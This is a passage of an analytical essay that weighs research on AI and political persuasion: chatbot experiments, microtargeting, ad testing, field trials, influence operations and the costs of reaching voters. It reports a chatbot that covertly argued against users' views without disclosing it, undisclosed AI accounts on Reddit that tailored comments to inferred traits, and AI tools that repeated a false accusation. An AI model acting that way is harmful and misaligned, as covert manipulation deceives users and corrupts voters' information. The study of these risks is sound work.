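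A campaign can thus count on the direction of the average effect, if its model follows instructions, and can estimate the rough size with a trial. It can't reliably predict whose views will shift, how long the shift will last or whether those people will act on it. The average also applies only to people who take part in the conversation, and participants in these experiments were paid to do so.

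Most of the British participants came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, typically at about £12 an hour. In the expert comparison, the median conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues note that their participants could have stopped after two turns without losing any pay, yet continued for seven on average, so the conversations must have held some interest. But these people had already set aside time for a survey and had little else competing for their attention, whereas a voter who gets a message from a tram campaign while cooking dinner can ignore it.

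Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues weighted their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education, and the results barely changed, so an unusual mix of ages or education levels is less likely to have produced the effect. But weighting can't show how people who would never start such a conversation with an AI would respond to one, or whether people who would start one are easier or harder to persuade than Prolific's users.

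A campaign's gains could depend heavily on how many people take part. Suppose a conversation raises the share of people who support the tram by 15 points, about what Chen and colleagues found for their two policies. If the campaign invites 100,000 voters and all of them take part, it gains 15,000 supporters. If only 2% take part and respond in the same way, it gains 300. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would add only another 300, the same as raising participation from 2% to 4%.

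## How much a persuader must know in advance

The chatbots in those experiments persuaded people almost as well without any information about them. This counts against the idea that manipulation requires a detailed model of the target. AI Impacts' copied brain is the extreme case of such a model. Many campaign professionals believe a milder version of the idea, that the right facts about a voter reveal the right message. Persuaders may also need to predict which message will work before sending it to everyone.

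### What personal details add

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers paid for advertisements aimed at people whose Likes suggested they were extraverts or introverts. In their database of users' Likes and personality test scores, people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts, and people who liked the science-fiction series Stargate tended to be introverts.

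The first experiment advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women. Those who saw an ad designed for their personality type were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw one designed for the opposite type. But only 390 women bought anything, so matching ads to personality raised purchases from about 10 to 15 per 100,000 women reached. The second experiment advertised a crossword app, with different ads for people high and low in openness, a taste for novelty over convention. Matching made people 1.31 times as likely to install the app.

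Both figures compare the right ad with the wrong one. A persuader who knows nothing about personality would not deliberately send people the wrong ad, but would send everyone whichever ad worked best overall. The results for each group show how that would have turned out:

| Audience | Response to ad for own type | Response to ad for opposite type |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (purchases per 100,000) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
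| Extraverts (purchases per 100,000) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (installs per 100,000) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (installs per 100,000) | 478 | 537 |

If every woman had seen the introverts' ads, about 13.6 per 100,000 would have bought from the retailer, compared with 15.1 under matching. Measured this way, matching increased sales by 11% instead of 54%, and a gain that small could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the low-openness ads did at least as well as the others with both groups, so matching gained nothing over showing those ads to everyone.

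Another criticism of the design, from Eckles and colleagues, is that Facebook's software decides which members of an audience see each ad and favours people who are likely to respond. The people who saw the two kinds of ad may therefore have differed in other ways, which a properly randomised experiment would prevent. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software can undermine field studies but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

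In their third experiment, Matz and colleagues found that a puzzle game's usual audience was introverted, so they replaced the company's excitable slogan ("Ready? FIRE!") with a soothing one about winding down after a hard day. Installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. An advertiser who knew nothing about introversion could have found the better slogan by testing both.

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared targeted messages with the single best message. According to MIT News, they first showed more than 23,000 people either no ad or one of many video ads about a US immigration bill or a universal basic income. They then used a computer model to work out from the results which ad suited which kind of person. In a second round, over 5,000 new people each saw the ad that had done best overall,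 a random ad, or the ad the model selected for them.

Choosing ads by one characteristic of each voter, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Using more characteristics, up to four in all, didn't help. The benefit differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller still in another experiment, which imitated a less common kind of campaign. If the best single ad for the tram gained 2 points, a 70% improvement would make it 3.4. To get that improvement, the tram campaign would have to know one fact about each voter and the average response of each group, which is far less information than it would need to model a voter's mind.

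The benefit of tailoring has been harder to find when a language model writes a new message for each person. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2023), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages with and without facts about the reader. The tailored messages moved people by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could have been due to chance.

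*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on how schools handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's characteristics and politics, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons for changing. The first three all moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected each method to beat the one before.

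*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 with these facts and humans without them were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. GPT-4 without the facts had no clear lead over humans. These results don't show how much the facts added, because a lead that just passes a statistical test and one that just fails it may be almost the same size.

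Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compared. Personalisation looks powerful when compared with a message made for someone else or with a human opponent, but much weaker when compared with the best generic message. Relative increases add to the confusion, since a very rare purchase is still very rare after a 54% increase. With their smaller sample, Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so their result is compatible with the 0.4-point gain in the much larger chatbot experiments.

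The effect of personalisation may also depend on what the persuader changes for each person. Tappin and colleagues used a model to choose between ads that could make quite different arguments. Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument each participant received, and the summaries for tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily, so GPT-4 had changed the presentation but left the substance much the same. Personalisation might be more effective if an AI had less obvious information about people than their age and politics, or if it built up a relationship with them over months. Neither study tested these possibilities.

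Some evidence still favours matching messages to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* matched real political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain to people's openness. The matched ads remained more persuasive than unmatched ones even when a pop-up warned people that they were being microtargeted. This comparison, too, is with unmatched ads rather than with the best single ad.

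### How much people differ

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for differences in how people responded to political ads during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a new national sample either current campaign ads or an ad for car insurance. In total, they ran 59 experiments on 49 political ads, with 34,000 participants.

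On average, a single ad improved opinions of the candidate it favoured by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It also moved intended votes by 0.7 percentage points, though that shift could have been chance. Effects were about the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in swing states and elsewhere, and for attacks and praise. Democrats responded more to ads for their own side, which fits Tappin and colleagues' finding that a single trait can be useful, but Republicans showed no such pattern. Ads tested in several different weeks worked about equally well each time. The argument from averages depends on this kind of stability, at least for the length of a campaign.

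A message could win over half its audience and drive away the other half, and its average effect would still be close to zero. Coppock and colleagues found no sign of this in the groups they compared, but they couldn't rule it out for groups they didn't measure, such as people with different personalities. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on digital campaigns for focusing on average effects across everyone and neglecting the groups that campaigns target. The criticism is strongest for voter suppression, where the persuader wants one side's supporters to stay at home and the other side's to vote. Discouraging both sides equally would be useless, so the persuader has to know who supports whom, though party registration or a postcode may be enough for that.

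Even very detailed records predict individuals poorly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was 15. They had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best models had an R-squared of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction. The best models did little better than a simple model that used four pieces of information.

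The challenge tested predictions six years ahead, not persuasion. An AI choosing its next sentence in a conversation has an easier task, and in the earlier experiments, the model that ranked a chatbot's draft replies did make the chatbot more persuasive. But the challenge suggests that even extensive data about Anna, the shopkeeper on the tram route, might not make her life predictable.

### Guessing which message will work

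A persuader who gives up on modelling individuals still has to choose what to say. Campaigns pay consultants for this. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked practitioners and members of the public which of 172 written political messages would be more persuasive. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

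Experts can sometimes predict which messages will work better. For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and forecasts tended to be higher for the messages that worked better. But all the groups expected larger effects than the messages had. A persuader relying on these forecasts might have chosen a reasonable message but badly overestimated its effect.

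Language models can do better than this in some settings. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which couldn't have been in the model's training data. GPT-4, now several generations old, was at least as accurate as human forecasters. However, the experiments covered many subjects and produced effects of very different sizes, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Ranking ten similar ads for the same tram line is harder, because the differences between them are small. A campaign could still use such forecasts to throw out weak drafts before paying to test the rest.

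Being better at writing messages may not help much either. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages from 24 language models on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether messages were coherent and on topic, which the best models already managed every time. If persuading people with a short text depended on understanding them deeply, the largest models should have had a bigger lead.

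### Testing instead of guessing

Campaigns can avoid the forecasting problem by showing each message to a sample of people and measuring its effect. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the complete records of such tests from Swayable, a company that runs them for Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns. The records cover 617 video ads from 51 campaigns in 2018 and 2020, tested on over 500,000 people. Because the records include every test, campaigns could not leave out the ads that failed.

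The average ad raised support for its candidate by 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020, it added 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 in other races. The standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the average effect, so if a typical ad gained 2 points, a fairly good one would gain 3. That small difference per voter adds up when a campaign shows the ad to millions.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried to explain why some ads did better. Research assistants recorded each ad's tone, the emotions it appealed to, who delivered the message, whether it gave facts and how professional it looked, among other features. Hardly any of these predicted success consistently. Pushier ads improved candidates' ratings more in both types of 2020 race, but this didn't hold for votes. Features associated with success in 2018 often weren't in 2020. A rule learned in one election may therefore be useless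 in the next, so a campaign has to run new tests each time.

A test can be worth running even if it sometimes picks the wrong ad. Suppose the tram campaign has two ads, one that would gain 2 points and one that would gain 3, and doesn't know which is which. If it shows each ad to 2,000 people and asks whether they support the tram, the measured difference between the ads has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The better ad comes out ahead about 74% of the time. With 20,000 people per ad, this rises to about 98%. At the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues assume, the smaller test costs $10,000 and the larger one $100,000. Asking people's opinions before they see the ad makes the comparison more precise, so fewer people are needed.

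Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many votes a campaign for the US Senate would gain by testing its ads. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to make and that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200. The second figure comes from earlier research and allows for ads having much weaker effects outside surveys. With $1 million to spend on advertising, a campaign would gain about 5,000 votes without testing and 1,600 more with it. With $5 million, it would gain about 25,000 without testing and 15,000 more with it. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing ads. Testing therefore helps rich campaigns most, because they can try more ads and show the best one to more people.

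An AI that writes drafts for almost nothing would remove one of these costs, but the campaign would still need people to test the drafts on. Testing ten drafts on 2,000 people each would cost $50,000 at the same price. A company that already talks to millions of users could test far more cheaply, because it could vary what its chatbot says and watch what users do next. But it would still need to observe the outcome it cares about. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can learn whether someone bought a product and adjust its advertising accordingly, but that reliable information about how people vote is much harder to get.

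Choosing ads by testing also relies on two assumptions. The first is that the ad that does best in a survey also does best when people see it at home. Hewitt and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this for campaign ads. An ad could have a strong effect that fades quickly, while an ad with a weaker initial effect keeps working until voting day. The second assumption, that the best ad stays the best for the rest of the campaign, has more support. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time.

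It is often much easier to predict whether a message will move people in the intended direction than to predict which message will work best. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study of 22 messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccination, in which every message raised vaccination by 1 to 3 points. A health service could have picked one at random and still raised vaccination, without knowing how any particular patient would react.

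### What tests on isolated people miss

In nearly all these tests, people watched an ad or read a message alone and answered questions straight afterwards. Outside a test, voters then talk to their families and colleagues. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* points out that many people pay little attention to politicians' messages and probably encounter them second-hand, in conversation or in friends' posts. A test that measures only the people who saw the message misses any effect on those who hear about it from others.

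A survey that measures only direct persuasion can lead a campaign to choose the wrong message. Suppose one tram ad persuades 3% of viewers with a complicated argument about property values, and another persuades 2% with a simple point about getting to the hospital. If each person the first ad persuades goes on to persuade 0.1 others on average, the ad gains 3.3 supporters per 100 viewers. If the simple point is easy to repeat, and each person the second ad persuades goes on to persuade 0.8 others, that ad gains 3.6. A campaign relying on the survey would have picked the first ad. Choosing a message is even harder in Granovetter's crowds, where the same leaflet could start a riot or do nothing.

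A persuader can test for this too, by assigning whole towns or groups of friends to different messages and measuring everyone in them, including people who never saw the ad. The news site experiment captured copying in a similar way. But there are far fewer towns than people. Suppose that without any campaign, support for a national policy varies between towns with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that a message changes support by half a point. Measuring that change with a standard error of a quarter of a point takes about 72 towns with the message and 72 without.

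A national campaign might manage this, and so might a platform that can divide its users into thousands of separate communities. The tram campaign has only one town, so although it can test its ads on individual residents, it can't find out how the whole town will react without running the campaign. Even a trial across 144 towns wouldn't show what happens once a campaign runs nationally and newspapers and opponents notice it.

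## Field experiments outside the paid conversation

Outside experiments, people usually open a chatbot for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal, and politics comes up only when they mention it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under those conditions by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

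Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about one-eleventh of the 0.36 shift from the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert shift is equivalent to about 1 percentage point and the open one to about 21.

The covert effect may even have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce it. But even an effect two standard errors above the estimate would be only a third of the open conversation's effect.

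Fading can explain only part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, while the covert arguments came at various times over two months. If persuasion loses 60% of its strength each month, as earlier one-month follow-ups suggest, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would keep about half their combined effect. Fading at that rate could reduce 0.36 to 0.18, but not to 0.034.

Two other explanations seem more important. The policy may have come up too rarely, or the chatbot may have argued less forcefully when it had to fit its points into an answer about something else. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Even perfect forecasts of public opinion wouldn't have solved this problem, because the chatbot would still have had to wait for users to mention the policy.

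A company that controlled a popular chatbot could try harder to persuade users, for example by having the chatbot raise the subject, although users might notice and leave. Chen and colleagues warn that anyone who gained control of widely used AI systems could use them for mass persuasion. Even an effect of one percentage point could matter at that scale. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* cites an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, 1% of whom is about 1.2 million people. But Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. A persuader who wants a particular outcome can win over only people who don't yet support it, so if half the users already do, the gain is closer to 600,000.

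*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes another covert trial, on people who hadn't agreed to take part in any experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran 34 AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, tailored to users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which the AI inferred from their earlier posts. After moderators and users objected, the draft paper was no longer publicly available, so there is no dependable estimate of how persuasive the accounts were. Even a dependable estimate would have little bearing on reluctant audiences, because people on this forum ask for counterarguments.

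### What a conversation costs

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to find people willing to talk to one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* therefore bases its cost estimates on tests of both of Zaller's steps, receiving a message and accepting it.

The researchers measured acceptance in an experiment with 5,198 people on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some participants discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it, and a control group watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human.

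To measure reception, the researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that every conversation has the lasting 5-point effect found in the survey, so it takes 20 conversations to gain one supporter. The Meta figures count anyone who made at least one statement to the chatbot. Counting only people who made two or more statements raises the price with the $1 reward from $53 to about $73.

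The $100 estimate for ordinary campaigning is based on YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, at 5 cents per view. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's survey effect would remain in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

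The comparison depends heavily on that choice. If 14% of the ads' survey effect persists outside the survey, which is the experts' median estimate, a vote gained through YouTube costs about $7 instead of $100. Ads become cheaper than all three chatbot options once just over 2% of the effect persists. The chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside a survey too, since people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. The chatbot estimates of $48 to $74 per vote therefore don't show that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade voters.

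The field experiments do show how hard it is to start a conversation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) considers this a bigger obstacle to AI persuasion than making the AI persuasive. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) made two or more statements to the chatbot. Text messages may not do much better. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign in the 2026 US midterms responded to its chatbots.

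Showing the Meta ad to 130 million American adults would gain an estimated 57,000 votes. The researchers estimate that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes. At 14% instead of 1%, the same YouTube ads would gain about 294,000 votes, so the researchers' view that ordinary campaigning is easier to scale fits these figures better if 1% is too pessimistic.

Newer models could lower the cost of chatbot persuasion. In Chen and colleagues' later experiment on the same tuition policy, chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, up from about 13. If the same fraction of the effect lasted five weeks, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $31 and $47. But on the minimum wage, the newer chatbots moved people by only 13.6 points, which would leave the original estimate almost unchanged.

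### Canvassers and advertisements

Human campaigners also struggle to get voters' attention, and researchers have tested campaign methods in real elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on whom Americans vote for in general elections.

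This is a serious problem for the argument from averages, because multiplying an effect of zero by a million voters still gives zero. The campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed had done better in surveys, gaining between about 1 and 2 points when people watched them. A persuader who relied on such surveys could choose the best available ad and still badly overestimate how many votes it would win.

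Kalla and Broockman found exceptions. Campaigns that contacted people long before election day sometimes persuaded them when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and they invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. They were more effective in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't simply follow a party label. A vote on a tram line is a ballot measure, so the tram campaign has better prospects than a presidential candidate.

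Large trials of online advertising have also found small effects. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen, Coppock and colleagues, 2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media ads against Donald Trump in five closely contested states in 2020. The ads had no detectable effect on turnout overall. They appeared to raise turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lower it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The evidence that the two groups responded differently was stronger than the evidence that turnout changed in either group. Public records show who voted but not which candidate they chose, so the study couldn't measure whether the ads changed anyone's choice.

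In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the vote, in a trial with more than 60,000 participants. This had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. But the trial removed both sides' ads at once, so it can't rule out that each side's ads worked and the effects cancelled out. If so, a campaign that stopped advertising while its opponent continued could lose votes.

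### Votes gained through friends

Most of these trials measured effects only on the people a campaign tried to reach. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) also measured effects on those people's friends. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million Facebook users saw a reminder to vote, with a button to report that they had voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder.

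The researchers checked a sample of these users against public voting records. The version with friends' pictures raised turnout by less than half a percentage point, and the version without pictures had no detectable effect. Because they had assigned the messages at random, the researchers could also compare people whose close friends had seen the reminder with similar people whose close friends had not. They identified close friends by how often users interacted on Facebook. They estimated that the message added about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

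Spillover here was more than four times as large as the direct effect. As in the news site experiment, the measured average already included the spillover, so nobody needed to predict which friends would talk to each other or trace how the idea of voting passed from person to person.

Such an average is useful for planning only if it is reasonably stable from one occasion to another. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence that it is. The paper reports a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, when many other campaigns were also urging people to vote. The message again raised turnout among both recipients and their close friends, and the total effect on friends was again probably larger than the direct effect on recipients.

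A change of opinion may not spread in the same way. Most people already agree that voting is good, so a friend's example only has to remind them to do it. Someone who changes their mind about the tram may have friends who disagree, or may never mention it. The Facebook message was also non-partisan. A campaign that used it to bring out its own supporters would also bring out some of their friends on the other side.

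### Repeated exposure

Campaigns rarely send a message only once, and a chatbot can talk to the same person every day. A small effect could become large if each exposure added to the last. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effects of partisan news accumulate in this way. In the first experiment, participants read an MSNBC article supporting marijuana legalisation, a Fox News article opposing it, or an article about grocery shopping. They returned a week later, when many read a second article, and answered a final survey a week after that. Two further experiments used articles and video clips about breaking up large technology companies.

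A short article or clip could still have an effect a week later, but the researchers concluded that detecting whether such effects accumulate would require an unrealistic number of participants. The test needs so many people because it compares two effects that are already small. Suppose one article moves opinion by 2 points, on a scale where people typically lie 25 points from the mean. An experiment with about 4,900 people, half of whom read the article, has an 80% chance of detecting this. Suppose a second article, equally persuasive on its own, adds only 1 point for people who have read the first. To have the same chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need about 78,000 people, divided into groups who read neither article, only the first, only the second, or both. A third of the participants in Baum and colleagues' first experiment had dropped out by the second survey,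 and at that rate the researchers would have to recruit nearly 118,000.

Earlier studies disagree about how much repeated exposure to partisan news changes people's views. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment by Matthew Levendusky in which a second exposure to like-minded partisan news moved people further, but by less than the first. Other research found that repetition added nothing, or that hearing opposing arguments undermined the effect. Records of what people watch over many years show larger shifts in opinions and votes. But viewers choose their channels, so it is often unclear how much a channel changed their views and how much they chose it because it suited views they were already developing.

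*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* predicts that chatbots will become more persuasive as users learn to trust them and form relationships with them. Kalla's trial found no sign of a large increase in persuasion over eight weeks, although the chatbot could argue only when the policy came up. Eight months of social media ads also had little effect in 2020. Neither trial varied only the number of exposures, so they can't show how much an additional conversation would add.

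### From participants to the electorate

Among the people whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed again after ten months, the effect of AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale of agreement. If a campaign reached 10% of voters and had the same effect on them, the average opinion of the electorate would shift by 1.29 points at first and by 0.1 × 1.9, or about 0.2 points, after ten months. The table shows how this changes with reach, using 40% as the share of the effect that remains after one month, in line with Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier result:

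| Share of voters reached | Shift straight after | After one month | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Most campaigns would struggle to get even 10% of voters into a conversation. If voters everywhere responded as they did to the Meta ad, showing it to the whole electorate would put the campaign in the top row. The operator of a popular chatbot could reach 10% much more easily. But if it relied on covert argument and got the same 1-point effect as in Kalla, the electorate would shift by only 0.1 points before any fading.

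Repeating the conversations could help, but how much depends on whether the effects add up. Suppose a campaign talks to the same 10% of voters every month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next month. Measured right after each conversation, the shift among those voters would level off at 12.9/(1 − 0.4), or 21.5 points, which is about 2.2 points across the electorate. If each conversation only restores the original effect, the shift across the electorate stays at 1.3 points, which the campaign could also get from a single conversation just before the vote. People would also have to keep coming back, and if one in five dropped out each month, only 13% of the original audience would take part in the tenth conversation.

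Spillover between friends could also increase the total. If opinions spread as strongly as voting did on Facebook, the shift of 0.2 points after ten months would become about 1.1 points. But the Facebook estimate comes from a reminder to vote, and a tram campaign would need its own measurement of spillover.

Even without spillover, a gain of 0.2 points might matter in a close vote. Suppose that each point on the agreement scale adds a point to the yes share, and that the tram vote is tied, with the same 3-point uncertainty in the margin as before. The gain would then raise the campaign's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

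## Real campaigns and public backlash

Nobody can rerun a real tram vote without the campaign to see whether 0.2 points made a difference. Reports of actual campaigns describe what a persuader did and what happened next, but without a control group they rarely show that one caused the other. They also leave out many cases, because few people write about propaganda that went unnoticed and nobody can write about operations that stayed secret.

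A campaign may also mislead observers about its methods. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy and seemed to lag badly in advertising. Outsiders learned only later how heavily it had relied on digital ads and voters' social media data. The most important uses of AI in the 2026 US midterm elections may likewise become known only after several years.

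### Influence operations

One of the most closely measured operations took place on Twitter before the 2016 US presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close ties to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during the campaign and collected the posts in their feeds. They estimate that Russian posts could have reached 32 million Americans in eight months.

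Most of those people saw very few of the posts, since 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the operation mainly reached people who already supported Trump.

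Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. Their best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so even a gain of 0.78 points among them would be about 0.16 points across all adults. If all those votes came from Hillary Clinton, the margin would change by about 0.3 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Clinton would have needed that state and others to become president.

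That calculation assumes the posts affected nobody outside Twitter. Eady and colleagues also warn that their data can't establish cause, because people chose whom to follow, and that a different audience might have responded differently. Still, the operation's problem seems to have been whom it reached. Better forecasts of public opinion would not have helped it much while its posts were going to committed Republicans.

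Some operations don't need to change anyone's mind to achieve their goal. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interview Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. Warren and Linvill studied 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's President Zelenskyy and his wife, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The campaign used influencers to introduce the stories to communities likely to believe them, and real users there then repeated them.

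The stories were unusually easy to trace because they contained words, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had used in connection with Zelenskyy before. Warren and Linvill counted the posts about him on X that contained these words before and after each story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy. Linvill argues that this can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because politicians may treat what people talk about as a sign of what they believe.

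Post counts include people mocking or correcting a story as well as those who believe it. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, and the campaign may have released others that didn't spread. But someone who wants attention can keep inventing stories without knowing which will spread, as an advertiser can launch many videos, and a single success can matter a great deal. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the network's inventions.

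AI makes such material cheaper to produce. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published more after it adopted AI, and that its articles did not become less persuasive. But more articles do not guarantee more readers. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, published in 2024. OpenAI rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread beyond their own accounts, and none scored above 2. Some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

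That report is now old, and an AI company sees only the operations it catches on its own service. Those operations may be clumsier than the ones it misses.

AI can also help a false story spread after it is posted. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone released a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, and argues that this gives a story more credibility than a social media post could. The effect on votes would depend on how many Texans asked those tools about Talarico and believed the answers.

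### AI in the 2026 midterms

Several American campaigns used AI in 2026 to hold text conversations with voters. In most cases a human writes the first message and the AI takes over when someone replies, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). One company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July.

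CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat running for Congress, who is "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Each chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, and campaigns use them both to persuade voters and to learn what they care about.

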